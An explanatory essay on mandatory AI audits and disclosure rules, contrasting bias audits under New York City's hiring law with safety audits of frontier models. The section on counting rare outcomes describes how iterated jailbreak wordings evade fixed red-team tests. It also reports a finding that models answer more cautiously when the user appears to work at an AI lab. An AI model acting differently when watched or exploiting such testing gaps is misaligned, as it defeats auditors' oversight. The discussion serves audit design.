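# Mandatory AI audits and disclosure rules for discrimination and catastrophic risk

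## Audits, disclosure and documentation: what each one is

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company that makes or uses it, against stated criteria. In the 2020s the European Union and several US cities and states began to pass laws that require some companies to undergo such audits, publish information about their systems, or keep technical records that authorities can request. New York City requires a yearly audit of some hiring software. Illinois requires audits of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. California and New York State require developers of such models to publish safety plans but do not require an audit.

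People often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights nonprofit. If a law requires an "audit" without specifying who does it, what they examine and against which standard, very different pieces of work can satisfy it.

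### Two harms, and the companies responsible

Suppose an employer receives ten thousand applications and buys software to score the résumés. The software marks down applicants with gaps in employment, which women have more often than men. As a result, the employer interviews 30% of the men who apply and 18% of equally able women. This can happen without anyone intending it, and rejected applicants cannot easily detect it because they see only their own results.

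US law calls this disparate impact, meaning a practice's unequal effect on a protected group, regardless of intent. The idea goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a power company that required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company could not show that they predicted job performance. The Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids such a practice unless business necessity justifies it, and Congress wrote the rule into statute in 1991. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary. The claimant can respond by identifying a less unequal alternative that serves the employer's purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt. A measured gap between groups is therefore evidence for a claim but does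 not by itself prove a violation.

The other harm is rare and very large. For example, a general-purpose model that answers biology questions for students and laboratories could also tell someone who wants to spread a disease how to grow and handle a pathogen, giving them steps they could not have worked out alone. The victims would never have used the model or dealt with the company that built it. Unlike in hiring, an auditor has no large set of past decisions from which to estimate how likely this harm is.

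The laws divide duties between developers and deployers. The developer builds an AI system or model; the deployer uses it on people. In the hiring example the software vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer, and the outcome depends on both, because the vendor decides what the score rewards and the employer decides where to advertise and where to put the cut-off. For the most capable models, attention falls mainly on developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a long proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, confine their scheme to developers on the ground that developers control a model's basic capabilities and behavior. (They count a system as "frontier" if it performs within a year of the state of the art. The US state laws count computing operations instead, and draw the line at 10^26 in training.)

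One company can hold both roles. A firm that builds a résumé screener on someone else's general-purpose model is a customer of the model's developer and the developer of the screener. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of such a firm is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

### Who does the examining

A company can audit its own product, a customer can audit a supplier's, or an independent body can do the audit. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on how to design audits for AI governance, calls these first-, second- and third-party audits. A developer's in-house ethics team does first-party audits, or self-assessment. A city does a second-party audit if it tests facial recognition software for bias before signing a contract to buy it, to check whether the product meets the contract's terms. Third-party auditors are independent, at least ostensibly, and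 are engaged specifically to conduct the audit, typically against standards fixed beforehand.

Bogen ranks self-assessment as the least independent approach, but insiders have access that outsiders rarely get, and their work leaves documents that others can examine later. However, insiders may not want to find problems. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), which reports on pilot audits of machine-learning systems, identifies a possible conflict of interest even when the examiner is a customer or another team in the same company. For most products, European product law lets the manufacturer itself declare that they meet the rules, provided it tests them and keeps technical files. An accredited outside body must review the riskier ones.

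Writers disagree about whether an outside auditor counts as a third party when the audited company hires and pays it, as is normal in finance. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), on audits under EU law, classes this auditor as second-party and keeps "third-party" for organizations that have no contract with the company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired auditor "external" and reserves "third-party" for regulators, journalists and nonprofits that the company has not hired. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, counts a paid auditor as independent if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest, such as a ban on selling the same client other services, legal liability for false assurance, or selection of the auditor by the government. Several of the framework's authors work for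 an auditing firm, BABL AI, and so have a stake in the answer, but theirs is the usage that fits the statutes. New York City's hiring law, for example, allows paid auditors, and Lam and colleagues have performed audits under it. In what follows, a third-party audit is an examination against stated criteria by a body independent of the one examined, and being paid by the examined company does not by itself end that independence.

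Journalists and academics have exposed serious faults in AI products by probing them from outside, but *Outsider Oversight* and Lam and colleagues agree that this work is not an audit in the conventional sense. Lam and colleagues add that an audit needs formal access to the system.

### What they examine

The simplest audits examine a system's outputs. The auditor compares the system's scores or decisions across groups and does not need to know how the software works. New York City's bias audit is of this type. It depends on having the data, including the sex and race or ethnicity of the people scored.

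An audit of capabilities sets a model tasks to find out what it can do, including things its developer would prefer it did not do. For dangerous subjects, the tester also needs a version with few or no safeguards, because a refusal gives little evidence of the model's knowledge. A separate test of the version on sale shows whether the safeguards work. Testers' access varies widely. Those with "black-box" access can only enter questions and read the answers. "White-box" access lets them inspect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), training data and internal workings. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most third-party evaluations were still black-box.

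The last object of an audit is the company itself. Auditors check whether it complies with the law and its own policies, and whether its internal controls work. They look at who can stop a release, who can copy the weights, whether staff report incidents and whether anyone reads the reports. The evidence comes from board minutes, approval emails, access logs and interviews with employees. Brundage and colleagues want audits to reach this level to avoid "abstraction errors", which are wrong conclusions about a whole organization drawn from a test of one part. For example, a model can do well on every test and still be stolen. The opposite error is also possible, because a company can have every procedure in order while nobody has competently measured what its model can do. In hiring, similar scores across groups do not show how a manager then picks from the list.

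### Audit, evaluation and inspection

An evaluation here means a test of a model without a pass mark set in law. It yields a result, such as the share of laboratory-troubleshooting questions that a model answered correctly, and somebody else has to decide what result would be alarming. An audit ends in a verdict, such as pass or fail, and Lam and colleagues argue that people relying on an audit cannot act on it without one. For the same reason, they distinguish audits from impact assessments, which companies usually write about themselves and which have open-ended results, such as a ranked list of risks. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement or analysis of a model or company, and pair it with "verification", which means checking a specific claim.

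*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post by Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, divides the field differently, into generating facts and analyzing evidence. When METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tests a model for dangerous capabilities, it generates facts. When METR reviews a report that the developer Anthropic has written about the risk of sabotage by its own models, it analyzes evidence. Buck doubts that one organization should do both, since they require different skills, and criticizes *Frontier AI Auditing* for conflating them. Lam and colleagues make nearly the same distinction and favor reviewing evidence, because an auditor who has run the tests is badly placed to judge how good they were. They concede that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping. This advantage matters because a reviewer who sees only what the company has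 chosen to measure may never learn what it left out.

Developers also bring in outsiders for work that is not an audit. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says one function of third-party assessors is to supply extra expertise and capacity when a developer's own testers are stretched. This may well improve the testing, but an assessor in this role is more like temporary staff than a judge of the developer's work.

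Under either arrangement, somebody first has to produce sound measurements. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes reliable evaluations as notoriously difficult to construct. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) complain that developers and users often rely on fixed question sets, in-house demonstrations or brief trials, which reveal little about how a system performs in real use or whom it affects.

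In an inspection, government officials carry out the examination under legal powers. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can examine a food plant without being hired by it, and the agency can impose penalties if they find problems. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed, but these were evaluations rather than inspections because the developers gave access voluntarily. Official oversight can also become partly self-assessment. US aviation authorities delegated so much certification work to Boeing that, by the figures Brundage and colleagues cite, the company itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

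### What financial auditing shows an audit to need

Proposals for AI audits borrow heavily from finance, where the parts of an audit are easiest to see. ICAEW's *The five elements*, guidance from a British accountancy body, begins with three parties: the managers responsible for the information, the practitioner who examines it, and the users who rely on the result. The practitioner also needs criteria. In finance these are accounting rules, and the auditor's opinion must name the set it applies. ICAEW says criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A law can supply the criteria, as New York City's does for hiring tools.

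The auditor then needs evidence. Auditors of US public companies follow *AS 3101*, the reporting standard of their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). They examine evidence "on a test basis", meaning that they check samples, to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement. The public tends to take this as a guarantee that there is no fraud, and accountants call the difference the expectations gap. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that the evidence in audits of AI agents usually consists of logs and self-reports from the system under audit, which the agent or its provider could have altered. Even an auditor with privileged access may therefore be unable to establish what happened.

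An auditor's independence depends partly on how it is paid. In the Enron scandal, the auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning about $25 million from the company for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and could audit work it had helped to design. US rules now require the auditor's report to state that the auditor must be independent of its client.

The audit produces an opinion, issued in a report that carries the firm's signature, the city, the date and the year the firm began auditing that client. An opinion without reservations is called "unqualified". Under PCAOB's *AS 3105*, the auditor may have to qualify the opinion if the accounts depart materially from accounting principles, evidence was lacking, or the scope of the audit was restricted. A company that denies its auditor access to records therefore risks having the published opinion say so.

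Finally, somebody has to act on what the auditor finds. Investors and lenders can react to a bad opinion, and the law prescribes steps for illegal acts. If senior management and the board fail to correct a sufficiently serious illegal act, the auditor reports it to the board. The company must then tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, within one business day, according to Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019). If the company doesn't, the auditor must send the report directly to the SEC, a duty the SEC (1997) wrote into its rules.

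The PCAOB inspects auditors' work, and its inspectors have repeatedly criticized box-ticking. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the board saw audit quality continue to improve in 2025. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

### Disclosure and documentation

Disclosure means handing over information, whether or not anyone has checked it. Its effects depend on who receives the information. Competitors and critics can read and compare what a company tells the public, but criminals can read it too. Developers already withhold details of how their models might assist with chemical or biological weapons. A regulator can receive such details and trade secrets in confidence, but the public then depends on the regulator to read them and respond. Disclosure to the affected person is narrower. For example, a notice may tell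 a job applicant that software will score the application. The notice does not reveal whether the software treats groups equally, but it may prompt the applicant to ask for another procedure or challenge a rejection.

An audit can take place without public disclosure. Lam and colleagues note that most AI auditing efforts publish neither their results nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the board, and in some cases a regulator, gets the full report while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version.

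Model documentation records how a developer built and tested a model and which uses the developer intended. Developers keep some of it on file for customers or authorities and publish some as a model card, or as a system card if it covers the whole product around the model. Developers write these documents themselves, although many system cards also cite tests by outside evaluators.

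## Why the same measures are proposed against discrimination and catastrophe

A developer that documents its own model decides which tests to run and which results to publish. This is a problem whether the model marks down women's résumés or explains how to grow a pathogen, and many people propose audits and disclosure for both. Princeton CITP, a university center for technology policy, lists both bioweapons and biased decisions among the risks that call for evaluators independent of the companies.

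### The shared argument

The same measures are proposed for both risks partly because companies have better access than outsiders to evidence about their systems. An employer holds the records of everyone its software rejected, and the vendor knows which features of a résumé raise the score. A developer can run its model without safeguards and see what it will explain about pathogens. Outsiders usually can't get this evidence without the company's help. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Companies have the means to investigate their systems' effects, even if they don't always know them already. An employer may never have compared its selection rates by sex, and developers have a limited ability to anticipate the effects of their own systems.

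A company that assesses itself also gains from a favorable answer. An employer that measures a gap between groups creates evidence for a lawsuit against itself, so it may prefer not to measure. According to Brundage and colleagues, safety teams at frontier developers can face pressure to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a release date. Even honest colleagues in a close team talk one another out of doubts that an outsider may be more willing to voice.

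Buyers of many products can tell which one failed, so complaints and lost customers put some pressure on the company to fix it. That pressure is weak for both discrimination and catastrophe because victims can't trace the harm to an AI system. A rejected applicant does not know whether software, a manager or a stronger candidate was the reason. The German Marshall Fund's 2022 policy paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that opaque systems make such decisions harder to challenge. In an epidemic started with a model's help, victims can't trace their illness to an answer the model gave a stranger months earlier.

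Officials need evidence before they can write better rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Brundage and colleagues also expect auditors who work with several developers to compare them, see which lag behind, and pass on methods that work.

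The information gap by itself is a reason for disclosure. The case for audits rests mainly on the conflict of interest, since a company with a reason to flatter itself can also do so in a published report. Brundage and colleagues also argue that many details should stay confidential and take an expert to interpret, so publication would not be enough even if every company were honest. *Outsider Oversight* makes a similar point about algorithms in general, arguing that policymakers had focused on audits and impact assessments while neglecting a lesson from other fields, that third parties need an effective role.

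### Different reasons for one policy

People who work on discrimination want audits to provide proof. A disparate-impact claim requires selection rates for each group, which no single applicant can calculate. Publishing these rates in an audit can prompt a lawsuit, help a court decide one, or push the employer to look for a less unequal procedure. Some applicants will already have been harmed by then, but courts can award compensation and later applicants may get a fairer test.

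People who work on catastrophic risk want a warning, because compensation cannot undo an epidemic. Brundage and colleagues observe that in many industries rigorous oversight began only after major disasters. They want auditors to examine models that companies use only internally, as well as products on sale, because internal models can also cause harm. Applicants need published figures, but publishing a model's weaknesses could help attackers exploit them.

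Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that such groups cooperate without settling their differences. At the time, people usually described the divide as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Stix and Maas borrowed a concept from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Such an agreement suits urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible.

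Stix and Maas's examples for AI were norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection of public debate against disinformation, and rules against opaque systems that steer people's behavior. The list doesn't include audits, but they mention a certification scheme with specified safety tests as the kind of concrete policy the groups should agree on. They cite three historical cases as evidence that unity helps. Scientists who united around a few goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, and biologists set shared standards for genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Nanotechnology researchers quarreled in public in the early 2000s and, in their account, missed a chance to influence policy. These cases were picked as illustrations, so they can't establish how much unity mattered.

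Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind can break down without notice when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. They add that it can cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy, or settle on a phrase such as "responsible AI development" that commits nobody to anything. "Audit" could easily become such a phrase, and supporters of audits may not discover that they mean different things by it until somebody drafts a bill.

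### Objections and replies

People who work on discrimination may lose more than they gain from the partnership. Legislators have limited time, and a law on catastrophic risk lets them say that they have dealt with AI. California and Illinois define such a risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind, so unfair rejections don't meet the definition, however many there are. The scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose covers misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social effects such as addiction, but has no separate heading for discrimination. In an argument over priorities, someone can always make a speculative disaster large enough to outweigh a documented injustice. Stix and Maas describe how people focused on advanced AI might discount today's problems because they expect much larger changes to dwarf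 them.

Stix and Maas reply that rivalry hurts both causes, since policymakers who see two quarreling camps may treat them as interest groups. They also argue that unresolved harms such as surveillance and job losses can leave society more vulnerable to later dangers. A legislature can pass both kinds of law, since a frontier-model law does not repeal the law on discrimination. New York City adopted its hiring law in 2021, years before any state regulated frontier developers. This doesn't show that there has been enough attention for both since, and the historical cases in *Bridging the Gap* do not measure how much attention one cause takes from the other. The objection is most persuasive where a single bill or agency has to cover both harms, because staff and money used for one are then unavailable for the other.

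Another group of critics fears "audit washing", in which a company gets credit for submitting to an audit without fixing anything. The German Marshall Fund paper describes a privacy assessment that Google submitted under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several Google services during the same period. Such an assessment measures a company against its own goals, so it is easier to pass than an audit against an outside standard.

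Facebook's civil-rights audit failed for a different reason, which is that nothing obliged the company to adopt the auditors' proposals. The auditors were independent, and their harsh 2020 report described some of Facebook's decisions as significant setbacks for civil rights. Facebook promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all of them. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the people and organizations doing this work, warns that without common standards outsiders can hardly verify a claim that someone has audited a system, and that such claims may make bias worse. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* (2026) goes further and calls current fairness audits "legitimation theater".

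Catastrophic-risk audits are open to the same abuse. In December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore keep its pledge before its auditor has examined anything.

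The usual reply is to demand better audits, with outside criteria, qualified auditors and someone who must act on the findings. The German Marshall Fund paper itself welcomes audits on those terms. This reply works well for the Google and Facebook cases, where the missing parts are easy to name, but less well against the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, which argued around 2023 that audits displace stronger rules. Companies can treat required testing and documentation as a routine business expense without anyone asking whether they should sell the product at all. For example, a face-recognition system may be equally accurate for everyone and still be used for surveillance.

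But a ban also requires someone to check whether companies obey it. AI Now prefers that regulators investigate specific companies for breaches of clearly stated rules, rather than rely on broad audits. Much of this dispute is therefore about who sets the criteria and whether they include an outright prohibition. It is less clear whether audits draw political effort away from prohibitions.

Liability could replace most of these audits and disclosure rules. If a company must pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to take precautions and can choose the cheapest effective ones, using knowledge that no regulator has. Nobody needs to write a testing standard that may be obsolete in a year, and careful companies don't pay for inspections they don't need. Disparate-impact law already works partly this way. Audits could even weaken liability, because legislators sometimes consider giving companies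 that pass an audit immunity from lawsuits by people they have harmed.

However, a lawsuit needs a claimant who can find out what happened, and the rejected applicant cannot. In a catastrophe, damages could exceed everything the company owns. Beyond that point, a larger disaster costs the company nothing more, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. A court would also have to decide how far a developer is responsible for what a criminal did with its model.

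Brundage and colleagues argue that audits can support liability. The standard of care for frontier AI is unsettled, so a business that adopts a model may learn only after an accident that a court considers the decision negligent. A credible audit would let the business show beforehand that it had taken reasonable care. They also note that some insurers exclude AI-related harm, partly because it is poorly understood, and that audits could supply the data to price it. Audits and liability fit together even more closely in discrimination cases, because a claimant must prove the selection rates that an audit reports. Audits have these benefits only if the law treats a clean audit as evidence that a claimant can rebut.

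Some people who might otherwise favor audits worry about their cost and timing. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Such people are scarce, and Brundage and colleagues accept that even a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. CDT sees little agreement even on which risks matter most. A mandatory standard written too early could force companies to buy expensive measurements of the wrong thing, and auditors who make a living from those measurements would resist a change. CDT (2026), in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, cites New York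 City's hiring law as a warning, because its scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much.

Disclosure is an inexpensive way to start, and California chose it. Brundage and colleagues would instead begin with audits at the level of today's best practice and ask for more as methods improve. They define four levels of assurance and consider the upper two not yet feasible. They also want wide participation, because under a voluntary scheme careful companies pay for audits while careless ones spend less and make similar claims.

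The objection that it is too early to require audits applies differently to the two harms. Judges have spent more than fifty years working out what counts as disparate impact, so an auditor of hiring software can start from their rulings. Auditors of catastrophic risk have no comparable body of decisions. Waiting for one would be reasonable if mistakes were survivable, but the first conclusive evidence could be a disaster.

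### Counting common outcomes and judging rare ones

The same argument supports outside scrutiny for both discrimination and catastrophe, but it does not establish that an outsider will be able to find anything out. The two harms differ most in how much an outsider can learn about them.

If half of the employer's ten thousand applicants in the earlier example are women, and the software led to interviews for 1,500 men and 900 women, then 30% of the men and 18% of the women got interviews. With groups this large, chance can shift that 12-point gap by less than two percentage points in either direction. The auditor counted real decisions about real applicants, so nobody has to ask whether the test resembles actual use. Next year's applicants may differ, but the auditor can repeat the count with them.

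A safety auditor usually has no failures to count. The *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 article by Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, deals with the same difficulty in surgery, where a surgeon may report a series of operations without a single complication. Suppose that failures occur at a true rate p and that a test consists of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%; at any higher rate, the test would probably have caught a failure. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so the bound is

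p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when no failures have been observed. With 95% confidence, the rate is at most about three divided by the number of trials. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a complication can therefore rule out only complication rates above about 1 in 100. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure.

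Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight widely used sets of test questions. The largest had 2,100 questions, so a perfect result would leave an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 700. AdvBench, a well-known collection of harmful requests, has 520. A model that fails once in a thousand tries would have a 59% chance of completing a test of that size without a failure.

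The same calculation is encouraging for common failures. If a model fails once in a hundred tries, 299 independent prompts have at least a 95% chance of producing a failure. Kaur also shows how the required number of trials depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. The regulator needs 915 trials without a failure before approving the release. If the two possible rates are one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, the number rises to 92,097.

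Automated testing might make three million prompts feasible, but the rule requires independent trials. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If each group has 25 similar prompts and the answers within each group have a modest correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150.

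Deliberate misuse departs even further from the rule's assumption that each use is a random draw with a fixed chance of failure. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon tries a request, learns from the refusal, rewords it and perhaps asks other people what worked for them. If only one wording in a billion gets past the safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it, yet a person who finds it can use it again and publish it. The failure rate for everyone who copies it may then be close to 100%. Kaur makes the general point that, without some assumption linking the test prompts to the requests people will actually make, a test that finds no failures sets no upper limit on harm in use.

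A model's behavior may also depend on who is testing it. According to Krywko, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. They tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but a small effect matters when an auditor is trying to rule out a very rare failure.

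Testers can do better by imitating an attacker. Kaur counts an expert's hundred attempts, each based on the last, as one trial, but that trial can be very informative. In Kaur's illustration, the expert's method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the expert fails, that one trial is as reassuring as roughly 4,400 clean answers to fixed prompts used to look for a failure rate of one in a thousand. To obtain real percentages, a developer has to try the method on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the success rate. Without it, readers can't tell whether a failed attack means the model is safe or the attacker was weak.

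Kaur concludes that proof of safety against the rarest harms must come from something other than fixed tests. This is largely why safety audits tend to examine procedures. An auditor who can't measure the chance of a catastrophe can still check whether the developer hired capable attackers and gave them enough time, whether it fixed the problems they found, and whether someone with authority to stop a release saw the results.

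A company can pass such checks while its products break the law, as Google's privacy assessment showed. There have also been too few catastrophes to learn which procedures prevent them. If an auditor approves a biased hiring tool, the next set of selection rates may reveal the mistake, but a safety auditor who approves inadequate precautions may not discover the mistake for years.

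## New York City's hiring law: what a bias audit measures

New York City requires employers to measure how their hiring software treats men and women and people of different races. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies to use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. An AEDT is software, based on machine learning, statistics or AI, that produces a simplified output such as a score or a recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. The employer is responsible for complying. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product but doesn't have to.

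The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and it took effect on January 1, 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, was still writing the detailed rule then. The DCWP issued the final rule on April 6, 2023 and postponed enforcement until July 5, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's bulletin *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law* (2023).

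Before using a tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, along with the date it will start using the tool. The summary gives the number of applicants in each group, their results and the source of the data, and it must stay up for six months after the employer last uses the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

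The notice requirement is less strict than it sounds. The statute lets candidates request an alternative selection process, but under the rule employers don't have to provide one. Under guidance that the City of New York issued in June 2023, an employer can also post a general notice on its careers page and, ten business days later, use the tool for any job without a new wait for each vacancy. This largely addresses a complaint from NYU Langone Health, a hospital group that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year. In a comment on DCWP's rulemaking page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), it warned that the wait would prolong staff shortages. But an applicant who never reads the careers page may not learn about the software.

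The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500. Failures to notify candidates also count as separate violations.

### From selection rates to impact ratios

The auditor's arithmetic depends on what the tool does. Some tools choose who moves forward. For these, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number of people who moved forward divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio compares each group with the most successful one:

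impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example with 100 applicants of each sex.

| | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.8 |

Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact, which federal guidelines call adverse impact. The women in the example have a ratio of exactly 0.8, and it would have been 0.78 if one fewer had advanced. The résumé screener described earlier, which led to interviews for 30% of men and 18% of women, has a ratio of 0.6.

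The ratio alone doesn't show whether a gap could be due to chance. To test this, statisticians divide the gap between the two rates by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance would typically produce. They usually call a result of 1.96 or more statistically significant. The result for the table is about 1.4, so chance could easily explain the ten-point gap. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women had applied and advanced at the rates in the table, the result would be about 4.5. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) follows federal guidance and reports adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is also significant. New York City requires the ratio but not the significance test, though a reader who knows some statistics can do the test from the published numbers.

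Other tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to decide what score is high enough. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who scored above that median, and the auditor divides it by the highest scoring rate of any group to get the group's ratio. In the city's sample audit, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" puts 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82.

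The first draft of the rule, published in September 2022, compared average scores instead. The result would have depended on the scoring scale. If men average 60 points and women 40, the ratio is 0.67, but adding 100 points to everyone's score raises it to 0.88 without changing anyone's rank. Using the median solves this problem, but applicants learn little from the ratio if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, but the top 100 consists of 80 men and 20 women. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 100, 8% of the men and 2% of the women get an interview, which is a ratio of 0.25.

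Commenting on the draft, the company Holistic AI warned DCWP that the new measure could give misleading results when scores cluster around two separate values. Gerchick and colleagues criticize the city's metrics for not reflecting how employers use the tools.

### No pass mark

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 can publish the result and keep using the tool. According to the city's guidance, the law requires no particular action after a poor audit. The "culture fit" sample audit includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, with no comment on what the employer should do about it.

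Local Law 144 does not limit applicants' right to sue under other laws, and New York City's guidance directs discrimination complaints to a separate agency, the Commission on Human Rights. A published ratio of 0.5 could therefore still support a disparate-impact claim, although the risk of federal liability has become less certain. President Trump's 2025 executive order placed disparate-impact liability under scrutiny, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the order's effect on employment policy was still unclear.

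A reasonable argument for having no pass mark is that banning every tool below 0.8 would ban some that employers could defend as job-related and necessary. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". But a bias audit doesn't have to examine whether the tool predicts job performance, so it can omit the evidence an employer would need for that defense. Lam and colleagues think that mathematical tests alone cannot capture the effects of algorithmic bias or prevent discriminatory outcomes.

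The audit also doesn't compare the software with human recruiters. A commenter named Tim told DCWP that traditional hiring is "utterly dreadful" because a recruiter glances at a résumé for ten seconds, decides by instinct and records no reason. If recruiters working alone produced a ratio of 0.6, software with a ratio of 0.75 would be an improvement, but only the software's ratio would appear on the employer's website. This is a fair objection to judging the software by its ratio alone, but a weaker objection to publishing the ratio, since large employers could calculate the same ratio for their recruiters.

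### The people behind the number

Bias audits cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, using the categories that large employers already use to report their workforce to the EEOC. The combinations can show gaps that don't appear in the broader groups. In the city's sample audit of a résumé screener, women as a whole have a ratio of 0.98, but Hispanic women have a ratio of 0.83.

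The audit doesn't have to cover age, disability or pregnancy, although employers have long discriminated on these grounds too. Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, accepted the federal categories as a minimum in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* but wanted the city to consider others over time. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, pointed out in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) that this could be difficult because disability, religion and sexual orientation are hard to infer from limited information, and many people would rather not disclose them to an employer.

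Many applicants don't state their sex or race. The auditor leaves them out of the calculation and reports only how many there were. The city doesn't let auditors guess the missing answers, for instance with software that infers race. This avoids errors from wrong guesses, but if the people who decline to answer fare differently from the rest, the ratio will be wrong and nobody will be able to tell.

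The auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Ratios for such small groups are unreliable. In the résumé sample, 7 of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women were selected, giving a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. But these women are under 1% of the sample and are the only group with a ratio below 0.8, so an auditor could lawfully omit the only figure that the four-fifths rule would flag. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate and justify the exclusion. A careful reader could therefore calculate the ratio, but it would be missing from the column that most readers look at.

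The choice of whose applicants to count matters more. Employers that use the same tool may pool their data, and an employer can rely on the joint audit if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling helps small employers, which may not have enough applicants for a meaningful calculation. But the city doesn't require the pooled employers to have used the tool for the same kind of job. In an extreme case, a tool that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could have an impact ratio of 1.0 in the pooled data.

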